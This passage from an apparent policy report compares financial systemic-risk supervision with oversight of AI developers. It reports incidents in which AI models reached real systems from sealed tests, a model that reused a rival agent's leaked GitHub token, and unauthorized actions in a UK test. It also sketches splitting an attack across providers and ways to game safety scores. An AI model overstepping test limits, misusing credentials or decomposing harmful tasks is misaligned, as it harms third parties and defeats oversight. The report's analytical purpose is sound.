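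On the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, a pair of models gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time when both were wrong. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

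In a regression on Helm data, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effects were about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. A hospital that buys a backup model from a second company may therefore get less independence than it expects, especially if both models are accurate.

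In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions on the leaderboard. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Finding this overlap required comparing the two companies' results.

They also simulated a job market using real résumés. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit and rightly rejected, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that choosing among different models can fall well short of independent judgment.

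Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackled the problem that good models agree often simply because they are both right. Two models that are each correct 90% of the time will both be correct on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, removes this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

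Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. On questions with four options, two models with 90% accuracy would be expected to agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their score is about 0.46.

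Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers couldn't establish what caused it.

Both teams found that the similarity also weakens a common check, in which one model grades another's answers. When both models make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a more capable Llama model at 67%. A developer that uses a rival's model to look for errors in its own may therefore miss the errors the two models share.

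The two studies are less independent than they look, because Goel and colleagues used the same Hugging Face leaderboard that supplied most of the models in the other study. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Such cases may make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve. The similarity is probably real, given how far above chance it is, but these problems could make it look larger than it is.

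A later dispute shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it reported that the models' responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalyzed the responses in several ways for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), they did not find two clusters.

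Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline, which compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if two strangers wrote them. Much of the reported similarity came from the models answering the same question. Some remained after correcting for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied, so at least some of the sameness depends on how people use the models.

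None of this measures serious failures at AI companies. Some weaknesses carry over between different developers' models, but studies of exam answers and metaphors can't show how many. The models in the two exam studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. If similarity has kept rising with accuracy, today's models would be more alike than those were, but the older results can't show whether it has.

### Where the developers differed

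The Irregular tests also contain evidence against joint failure, because models exposed to the same fault reacted differently, and the amount of harm depended partly on the model. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Anthropic models, recognized that it had reached a real system and carried on in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it wasn't. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, and so did Google's Gemini, according to Sabin.

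Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, and three of the four came from one company. Models from one developer can evidently behave as differently as models from rival developers, which makes it harder to treat a developer as a single unit that either fails or doesn't.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two developers' models in the same exercise. It gave the models internet access to download tools but didn't tell them exactly what else they could use it for. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the exercise. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two and another developer's models for the other 17. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions in the institute's testing. OpenAI doesn't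 say how many runs each model had, so these counts can't be turned into failure rates, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the models behaved differently.

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. The search was a rough check on whether the same kind of failure had occurred at rival developers. Anthropic found the Irregular incidents but no case in which Claude had deliberately tried to escape. That is reassuring, although Anthropic was reviewing its own models and had an interest in the answer. It has since been in talks with METR, an independent evaluation organization, about an outside review.

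Some failures may come mostly from how one company is run. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. A court may reject these allegations, but if he is right, better supervision of OpenAI would do more to prevent similar incidents than comparing it with its rivals.

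The timing of announcements can also mislead, because when one company's disclosure prompts others to check their records, announcements cluster even if the failures were unrelated. Four developers announced break-ins within seven weeks, but the incidents had happened earlier, and Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. These incidents did share a cause, but the evidence for that is Irregular's confirmation and the matching details, not the timing.

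### Common exposure and contagion

Most of the evidence so far concerns common exposure. The 2026 incidents provide much less evidence of contagion, where one developer's failure causes or worsens another's.

| Incident | Developers involved | Common exposure | Contagion between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | An internet connection left open by mistake | None reported |
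| UK AI Security Institute test | OpenAI, Anthropic | Internet access with unclear limits | One small case |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | None reported | None reported, but the victim supplies many developers |

The small case occurred during the UK institute's test. Another developer's agent had left a GitHub token, a credential that works like a password, where anyone could find it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the token and used it while looking for a way into the simulated network. It took advantage of a rival model's mistake, although nobody had planned for the two to interact.

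The consequences were minor. The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A spokesperson told The Record that the institute's investigation had found no harm. One reused token is too little evidence for a theory of cascading failures, but it suggests that failures could spread between companies that have no dealings with each other, because their agents use the same internet.

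A model of financial markets helps to explain why the difference between exposure and contagion matters. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a separate work from the European report of the same name, studied traders who use AI systems with similar errors. In their model, losses are multiplied by

$$\mathcal{M}=\frac{1}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{\phi\rho\beta}{\lambda'}$$

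where $\phi$ is the share of traders using AI, $\rho$ is how closely their signals match, $\beta$ is how strongly their predictions feed back into the values they are predicting, and $\lambda'$ is how much trades move prices. If there is no feedback, $\beta$ is zero and the multiplier is exactly 1. The traders still make the same mistake together and prices swing more, but the mistake doesn't feed on itself. With feedback, Meng and Chen estimate that extreme losses grow by 18% to 54%. The estimate depends heavily on their assumptions, but the role of feedback is clear from the formula.

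When the five banks all sold the same bond, every sale lowered the price for the other four. AI developers have no obvious equivalent to this strong feedback. When Irregular's mistake led a Claude model into a real company's database, the incident didn't make Gemini any more likely to do the same. The joint-failure example contains no contagion either, yet the shared flaw makes it about 33 times as likely that three developers fail in one year. On present evidence, a supervisor would learn more from listing the suppliers, tests and weaknesses that developers share than from modeling how one company's failure might spread to the next.

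## Can risk be added up across AI developers?

A supervisor who had listed everything AI developers share would still want to know how much risk they pose together and whether it is growing. In finance, adding up risk depends on extensive routine record-keeping, most of which has no counterpart in AI.

### What the data office can demand

OFR collects data from across the financial system and gets other regulators to collect theirs in the same form. Two sections of the U.S. Code, *Purpose and duties of the Office* and *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units*, set out its powers. OFR can require regular reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens the country's financial stability. It must first coordinate with the company's regulator and use data that the regulator already holds wherever possible. If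 a company refuses, OFR's director can issue a subpoena, enforceable in federal court, after finding in writing that the office needs the data.

The office can also set standards for data formats. Agencies on the council have three years to adopt a standard, after which OFR may apply it directly to the firms they regulate. OFR must publish reference databases of financial companies and financial instruments, so that two regulators can tell when they are looking at the same bond.

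The basic tool is the legal entity identifier, a code that stands for one company in every database. Issuers worldwide had given out about 3.1 million by fiscal 2025, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. *Hidden in Plain Sight?* (2023), from the derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA, explains their use. A regulator can search for every trade with a company's code and add them up. But a large group may have a separate code for each subsidiary, so the regulator also needs a record of who owns whom.

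Even then, the data need a lot of cleaning. ISDA describes how SEC staff prepared swap reports from 8,523 market participants. They converted currencies and removed trades in currencies that don't exist, along with single reports of more than $1 trillion. They still couldn't match 28% of the 133,025 securities behind the swaps to a standard identifier, so they left those out. The data had these problems even though firms were legally required to file the reports and the contracts had a definite value in money.

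OFR's clearest recent success concerns repo, in which a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards, in effect taking a short-term loan. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of this lending. OFR's new data collection added more than $5 trillion by covering deals that two firms make directly with each other, without a clearing house. No regulator could see that part of the market until about 15 years after Congress created OFR. OFR's data are also among those the New York Fed uses to calculate SOFR, the benchmark interest rate that replaced LIBOR, as Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains.

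### A shrinking office

OFR grew slowly until 2025 and then lost most of its staff. The figures below come from its budget request.

| Fiscal year | Full-time equivalent staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | $70.5 million |
| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

The staff figure for 2025 is an average, and staffing fell steeply during the year. The office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reported that the office told employees in March 2026 that it would make further layoffs, with a target of about 70 employees. Spending falls more slowly than staff because the 2026 estimate includes about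 $23.5 million in one-time costs, such as severance pay. The Data Center, which collects data, shrinks from 29 full-time equivalents to 10.

James Martin, introducing the Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), wrote that the office had sharpened its focus on core activities. Republicans in Congress had tried to all but abolish it in 2025, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work and that FSOC could do its own research. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs, replied that the office filled gaps nobody else did. Its repo data collection supports that claim, at least for one large market.

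Large financial companies pay for the office through a levy, so cutting the office doesn't reduce the federal deficit. But the levy didn't protect it from cuts, because the Treasury still decided how much it could spend. Charging developers for an AI data office may therefore not be enough to secure it.

### The positions nobody could see whole

Archegos Capital Management, which invested one American investor's private wealth, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. The case shows how adding up reports helps a supervisor. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reconstructed it in *Leverage and derivatives* (2022).

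Archegos made large bets on a few companies, mostly through total return swaps. It paid a bank a deposit, and the bank agreed to pay Archegos if a stock rose and to collect from Archegos if it fell. The bank usually bought the stock to offset its gains or losses on the swap. With a 20% deposit, a client with 100 million can take a position of 500 million. Archegos made similar trades with several banks. Each bank knew its own position with Archegos but not the others', and Archegos didn't have to disclose its stakes because the banks owned the shares.

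By the end of March, Archegos had an interest in more than half the shares of each of five companies, counting its swaps and the shares it owned. If five banks had each sold it swaps on 10% of a company, each bank would have seen a sizable position that it could probably sell in a few days, without knowing that half the company might come up for sale at once.

One of the stocks fell nearly 7% on 22 March and kept falling. Archegos couldn't pay what it owed on the swaps and defaulted on 26 March. With no client on the other side of the swaps, the banks sold the shares, and two of the stocks fell more than 27% that day. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.9 billion, while Morgan Stanley and UBS lost about $0.9 billion each. The banks that sold slowly tended to lose the most, much as in the example of five banks with one bond.

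American regulators had little data on these positions. Family investment offices were exempt from the reports that hedge funds file, and the rules on reporting such swaps to the SEC took effect only that November. European law already required banks to report them, and ESMA later found about two months of warning signs in those reports. Archegos's positions with banks in the European Economic Area had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March, and five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices.

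Most of the trades in the same data had gone through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. Archegos's recorded exposure therefore dropped sharply in early 2021, just before the real build-up, and a supervisor watching the total might have concluded that the danger was passing. An AI supervisor would have the same problem if a developer left a voluntary scheme or moved its models to another country. ISDA suggests that regulators sign agreements to share their data, which would help where governments trust one another.

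The pattern in the Archegos data is easy to find after the collapse. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) reports that risk officers doubted regulators' data would prevent a repeat, because the banks that traded with Archegos couldn't see the data. A bank could also have protected itself, without knowing about the others, by requiring larger deposits. Credit Suisse instead let the average deposit on its Archegos swaps fall from 20% to 7.5% in 2019, and a 7.5% deposit supports a position about 13 times its size. Archegos does illustrate missing information, but it is a weak example of systemic risk. According to ESMA, the collapse did not threaten financial stability, because markets were calm and the banks had enough capital.

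An attacker could similarly divide a project among AI developers, asking one company's model to map a hospital's network, a second to find flaws in a piece of software and a third to write convincing emails to staff. Each request could look harmless to the developer that received it. To connect the requests, a supervisor would need to recognize the same customer in several companies' records, roughly what the legal entity identifier makes possible for firms. Tracking private individuals this way would be far more intrusive, and most customers are doing nothing wrong.

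### Scores for the largest banks

Adding up one investor's swaps is simple in principle because every swap has a size in money. A bank's importance to the financial system has no natural unit, and the Basel Committee deals with this by using shares. It scores the world's largest banks on 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. For each indicator it works out the bank's share of the total for a global sample of banks. If $s_c$ is the bank's average share in category $c$, its score in hundredths of a percentage point is

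$$\text{score}=10{,}000\times\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}s_c$$

A bank with shares of 3%, 4%, 2%, 3% and 3% across the five categories has an average of 3% and a score of 300. The threshold for a globally important bank is 130. This bank falls in the second band, 230 to 329, so it must hold extra equity equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The equal weights are a judgment, and the committee caps the category for services that are hard to replace so that it can't dominate the score.

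A method like this could work for Mehta's tier of important AI developers. A regulator could average each company's share of computing power, of users and of the outside systems that depend on it, without converting users and chips into a common unit. But a score made of shares doesn't measure the total. If every bank doubled its assets and its links to the others, all their scores would stay the same. A regulator can therefore use the scores to rank firms by importance, but not to tell whether the system has become more dangerous.

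SRISK, developed by the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, does produce a total. It estimates how much equity a bank would lack in a severe market crash, usually a 40% fall over six months:

$$\text{SRISK}=kD-(1-k)\,W\,(1-\text{LRMES})$$

Here $D$ is the bank's debt, $W$ is the stock-market value of its equity, and $k$ is the fraction of its assets that it should hold as equity, often 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its stock-market value the bank would be expected to lose in the crash. Suppose a bank has debts of 950 and shares worth 100, and would lose half its market value in the crash. It would then have 50 of equity and total assets of 1,000. At 8% it would need 80 of equity, so it would be short by 30. The formula gives the same shortfall, 76 − 46 = 30.

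If a second bank would be short by 20, the two together would be short by 50. SRISK is easy to add up because both figures already assume the same crash, so nobody has to estimate separately how closely the two banks' fortunes move together. Estimating LRMES is harder, because it requires a long run of daily prices for the bank's shares and the whole market, and a way of extrapolating from ordinary bad days to a crash.

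AI developers have neither a required ratio of this kind nor a price that measures danger to outsiders. Alphabet and Meta have daily share prices, but these depend heavily on advertising revenue. An AI version of SRISK would need another way to estimate how the same shock would affect each developer.

### Three scores for one AI model

Mehta's system begins with individual models. What he calls Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is the damage score behind his surge index:

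$$\text{ECAR}(m)=C(m)\times A(m)\times R(m)$$

$C$ is the computing power used to train model $m$, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). $A$ rates the model's autonomy and $R$ its reach, both from 0 to 1. Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, an internal research agent trained with $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself, so he rates its autonomy at 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to the automated pipeline that builds the company's production software, so he sets its reach at 0.15 rather than close to zero. Multiplying the three values gives $3.15\times10^{25}$ "weighted FLOP".

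The company in the example has told the coordinator about only some of the tools the model can use. Mehta therefore gives each rating a range, 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach, and bases the requirements on the upper ends. The result is $6.4\times10^{25}$, about twice the central estimate. His strictest tier starts at $5\times10^{25}$, so the company's incomplete disclosure puts it in that tier. This rule is one of the better features of the design because it gives developers a reason to be open.

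Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much experts have tested the model by attacking it:

$$\text{CRTH}(m)=\sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i$$

Each team's hours, $h_i$, count for more if the team is independent of the developer ($\iota_i$) and has deeper access to the model ($\alpha_i$). In Mehta's example, 1,680 hours of work count as 588.

| Team testing Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
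|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. An hour of the national institute's time currently counts for 0.40, compared with 0.30 for an hour of the developer's own. At that weight, the institute would need 1,030 more hours to make up the difference, but with full access it would need only 412. A developer that wanted to meet the minimum in fewer hours would therefore have good reason to give outsiders more access.

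Mehta says the weights should also reflect the testers' ability, but his formula has no term for it, so an hour of testing by a novice counts as much as an hour by the person most likely to find the flaw.

The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. It combines how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, though Mehta gives no formula for this. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses less reliably during long tasks than in short exchanges.

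Model X is thus in the strictest tier on the first metric and below the minimum on the other two. The company would have to isolate it further from the network, cut off its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for more outside testing. These precautions seem sensible for such a model. An experienced engineer might have recommended most of them without the scores, after reading that a poorly tested agent could write to production software, but the scores would make her advice harder for the company to ignore.

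### Improving the score without improving the model

Once a score determines how much testing a company must pay for, the company has a reason to lower the score in the cheapest way. Banks did this with risk-weighted assets. Regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and banks favored assumptions that produced low numbers. Under the latest Basel rules, the figure a bank uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5.

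Mehta proposes three similar defenses for AI: the standard rating tables, audits with penalties for misreporting, and publication of the developer's own rating next to the standard one, so that anyone could see a gap. He adds that a developer gains nothing by skipping tests, because a low CRTH raises its requirements.

These defenses would catch a developer that gave itself a generous rating, but they would do less about one that changed what evaluators rate. For example, the developer could split Model X into two slightly different versions and give each to half the users. If the reach of each version fell by half, each would score $3.2\times10^{25}$ on the cautious figures, below the strictest tier, even though the company was running as much AI as before. Mehta's tier for important developers would help because it scales requirements to a company's whole footprint.

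A company could game CRTH differently, by paying contractors to repeat attacks that had already failed. This would add hours without teaching anyone anything new. Mehta recognizes this and wants to discount repeated work, but someone would have to decide when two attacks count as the same. A developer could game ARS by training its model on the standard tests until it passed them reliably, or by making it refuse almost everything that sounded risky. Keeping the tests secret would help with the first problem but not the second.

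### Why three scores don't make a total

Even if these problems were solved and the supervisor had an honest score for every developer, it would still have to combine the scores into a picture of the whole sector. Mehta relies on "standardised aggregation" for this but gives no method.

Take three developers with scores of 3, 2 and 1. If the scores behave like the volatility of losses, a standard measure in finance of how widely losses vary, the combined figure is

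$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2+2\rho\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is each developer's score and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two developers' losses. The squares add up to 14, and the products of the pairs add up to 11.

| Correlation | Combined risk | How much the smallest developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

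The total can differ by 60% even if every developer's score stays the same. The smallest developer's contribution varies even more. It adds almost nothing to the total if its losses are independent of the others', and seven times as much if all the developers' losses move together. Borio's method sets each developer's requirements by what it adds to the total, so a supervisor who followed it would treat the smallest developer very differently depending on the correlation between losses, which the developer's own score doesn't measure.

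Adding the scores gives 6, the same as assuming full correlation. That is a cautious choice for a supervisor who knows nothing about the links between developers. But the sum would stay at 6 whether all three developers moved to the same cloud provider or to three different ones, so it would not show the changes that a system-wide supervisor is supposed to notice.

ECAR is also not a volatility, and nobody has shown how it relates to expected harm. A plain sum of the cautious figures has another weakness, which is that it can rise just because developers disclose less. If a developer that had disclosed everything about a model like X started withholding details, its score could double, from $3.15\times10^{25}$ to $6.4\times10^{25}$, even though the model hadn't changed. Mehta doesn't specify which figures his surge index uses. If it uses the cautious ones, many developers withholding details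 at once would look like rapid AI progress.

### Measuring how alike AI systems are

An index of AI monoculture, meaning heavy reliance on similar AI systems, would try to measure the missing correlation directly. The most detailed attempt to estimate the inputs to such an index uses data from financial markets. Meng and Chen, who derived the multiplier for extreme losses from a model of traders who make similar errors, estimate the terms in its formula from 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported to the SEC between 2013 and 2024.

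The paper estimates the correlation between AI traders' signals at about 0.60, based on how much returns differ among managers in its AI group. It also estimates that about 70% of managers use AI, and it sets the strength of the feedback from predictions to values at 0.28, based on how long prices stay away from their estimated fair value. The product of these three numbers is about 0.12. Dividing it by the price impact of trades gives a value of $r$ between 0.15 and 0.35, which implies the 18% to 54% increase in extreme losses.

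Meng and Chen also test whether shared signals cause the pattern. If AI traders make the same mistakes as one another in calm markets and crises alike, the spread of their returns should be about as wide in both. If heavy borrowing were the cause, the spread should widen in a crisis because firms would sell at different speeds. The spread in a crisis was 1.08 times as wide as in a calm market for the AI group, which could not be distinguished from no change, and 1.41 times as wide for the human group. Meng and Chen accept that the test is weak because it uses quarterly data with few crises.

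The share of managers who use AI is inferred from how far managers' portfolios have converged, but portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of passive funds. An index built on this figure might partly measure ordinary herding.

A supervisor of AI developers would know exactly which company made each model, so it could compare the models' results on the same attacks and calculate how test failures correlate between each pair of developers. But it would not have a large set of records of real-world outcomes, so it couldn't check whether models that fail the same tests also cause harm at the same time.

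### Counting without a common unit

Financial regulators don't always require a single measure of risk. In April 2023 FSOC proposed an *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (Federal Register, 2023). The council named eight common vulnerabilities, including heavy borrowing, interconnections, concentration and operational risks such as cyberattacks. It suggested separate measures for them, such as the ratio of debt to equity for borrowing and statistics on cyber incidents for operational risk. It proposed no formula for combining these measures, and said that its evaluation of any potential risk would depend heavily on the facts.

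An AI supervisor could work the same way now, starting with incident counts. Developers would need to share a definition of an incident, since there is disagreement over whether the Irregular break-ins were one event or several. They would also need to report how many runs they reviewed. Six bad runs out of 141,006 at Anthropic can be compared with another developer's record only if that developer also gives its total. Without these totals, the company that looks hardest for incidents will seem the least safe.

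A map of shared suppliers is probably the most useful addition. Each developer would list its cloud providers, testing companies, main software packages and data sources, and say how long it would take to replace each one. If four developers used the same testing company and could switch within a week, its failure would be a nuisance. If two relied on the same cloud provider and needed a year to leave, the supervisor would have more reason to worry about that provider, even though fewer developers used it. The supervisor could see this without a score, but would need common names for suppliers. Models would need common names too, since a product may run on a modified version of another company's model, and the supervisor would need to trace that link much as financial supervisors trace who owns a company.

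A supervisor can easily count threshold crossings, but they are hard to compare because each developer sets its own danger levels and chooses its own tests. If three developers report in one quarter that a model has reached their danger level for cyberattacks, the reports may point to a change across the sector, or they might reflect three different abilities. The supervisor could ask all three to run one common test alongside their own. Whether she could require the reports or the common test depends on legal duties to report, which so far cover only some developers and some kinds of incident.

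Two publications already cover multiple developers. The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 models and tracks how their abilities and safeguards have changed. Because one institute ran the tests, the results are easier to compare than figures that companies publish about themselves. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, reviews published research on what AI can do and what risks it poses. It covers a much wider range of topics, but the experts rely mostly on what others have chosen to publish and can't require developers to hand over anything.

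Both are closer to a survey of the frontier than to a measure of joint risk. For instance, the institute reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. That is a serious failing, but it doesn't show whether the same jailbreak works on several systems. The institute could find out by trying each jailbreak on the other developers' models, and publish only the number of systems each one defeated.

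## Could AI developers be stress-tested together?

An institute that tried each jailbreak on several developers' models would be running a very small stress test. Bank supervisors run much larger ones and normally use the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold.

### Nineteen banks in 2009

The first American stress test took place during the financial crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that large banks often couldn't say how much they stood to lose on mortgages, and that investors assumed the worst. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury in 2009. His speech and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* describe the test procedure.

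1. Supervisors wrote two scenarios for every bank holding company with more than $100 billion in assets. One followed what forecasters expected in February 2009. The other was a deeper and longer recession with a further steep fall in house prices.
2. Each bank supplied data on what it held, and supervisors checked the data and the bank's own assumptions.
3. Supervisors used economic models to turn the scenario into a loss rate for each kind of loan, and from these they projected each bank's losses.
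4. They worked out how much capital each bank would need to absorb its losses, stay above the regulatory minimum and keep lending.
5. They published the scenario, the basic method and every bank's result.
6. Any bank that fell short had six months to fix the problem.

Projected losses were as much as $599 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal headline that beSpacific recorded at the time. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of the ten raised what they needed from private investors. Barr calls the work remarkably successful. He took part in it and may be inclined to judge it favorably, but bank shares did recover after the results came out in May.

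He gives much of the credit to a government backstop. The Treasury had money ready for banks that couldn't raise their own, so supervisors could publish a bad result without starting a run. AI has no equivalent, which affects how much of a joint test anyone should publish.

### Thirty-two banks in 2026

The Federal Reserve now runs the tests with its own models, using data that banks report to it. Its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) covered 32 banks. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The banks lose nearly $708 billion in total. Their combined ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets drops from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank stays above the 4.5% minimum.

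Results varied widely between banks. The ratio fell by 8.2 percentage points at Deutsche Bank's American arm and by 0.1 at Synchrony, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*.

In most years, the Fed uses the result to set a bank's stress capital buffer, which equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio would fall by 3 points and its planned dividends are worth 0.5 points, it must hold 3.5 points on top of the 4.5% minimum, or 8% before any other requirements. The 2026 results did not affect the buffers, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to leave them unchanged until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

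The Fed had asked for those comments under pressure, after bank trade associations sued in December 2024 over the secrecy of parts of the test. It then published the equations, variables and coefficients in its models (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). On 30 September 2026 the board finalized the changes by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

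### What a fixed scenario leaves out

The Federal Reserve sets the 28 variables in its main scenario in advance and applies them to every bank. They don't change in response to what the banks do. A test like this, applied to the five banks that held the same bond, would start with the 2% fall in the bond's price and record a loss of 2 at each bank. It would miss the further 1.7 that each bank then lost because all five were selling, which was nearly half of its total loss.

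Supervisors can roughly allow for this by starting with a bigger shock. A 58% fall in share prices presumably includes some panic selling. But the test assumes the same fall whether the banks own similar assets or different ones, so it can't show whether their similarity makes things worse.

The Fed's stress tests do include some links between firms. Some large banks must also survive the default of their largest counterparty, and Barr says that since 2022 the Fed has run extra scenarios in which big nonbank firms fail. These additions include a bank's losses from another firm's failure, but not how the bank then responds or how its response affects other firms.

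### Asking firms how they would react

The Bank of England tried to fill this gap with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024. The Bank of England (2024) calls it the first exercise of its kind in the world. *Bank of England to deepen systemwide stress test in 2024* reports that the exercise gathered information from more than 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and clearing houses.

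The scenario was a sudden geopolitical crisis that hit financial markets over 10 days. Yields on British government and corporate bonds jumped, and a hedge fund defaulted. In the first round, each firm told the Bank of England how the shock would affect it and what it would do. According to the Bank's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario*, the Bank wanted to know how much cash nonbanks would need, how they would get it, and whether banks would still be willing to trade and to risk a customer not paying. The Bank then based the second round on the firms' answers, so firms had to face the results of one another's decisions.

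The second round matters because one institution's plan can depend on another institution that plans to do something else. For example, a pension fund may intend to borrow from its bank in a crisis, while the bank intends to lend less. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, so the conflict is only apparent when the two are compared.

The Bank did find such gaps. Nonbanks overestimated how easily they could get cash, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*. Wiles (2024), *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results*, reports that sellers of sterling corporate bonds could outnumber buyers so quickly that prices would have to fall fast before anyone could trade, which the Bank called a "jump to illiquidity". The government bond market, which had nearly stopped functioning in 2022, had become more resilient.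 In a 2024 speech, *The SWES*, Lee Foulger of the Bank drew the general lesson that market participants can each behave rationally and still create risk together.

| | Federal Reserve, 2026 | Bank of England, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 32 banks | More than 50 firms of several kinds |
| Who works out the effects | The Fed, with its own models | Each firm, then the Bank |
| Do firms' reactions change the scenario? | No | Yes, in the second round |
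| Results for single firms | Published | Not published |
| Consequence for a weak firm | Normally a larger capital buffer | None |

The British exercise also has a weakness, because it relied on firms to say what they would do. In a real panic they might act differently, especially if they thought others were about to run. The Bank still found the exercise useful enough to repeat. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) describes a second one, launched that December and also with two rounds.

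### What AI companies and governments have tried

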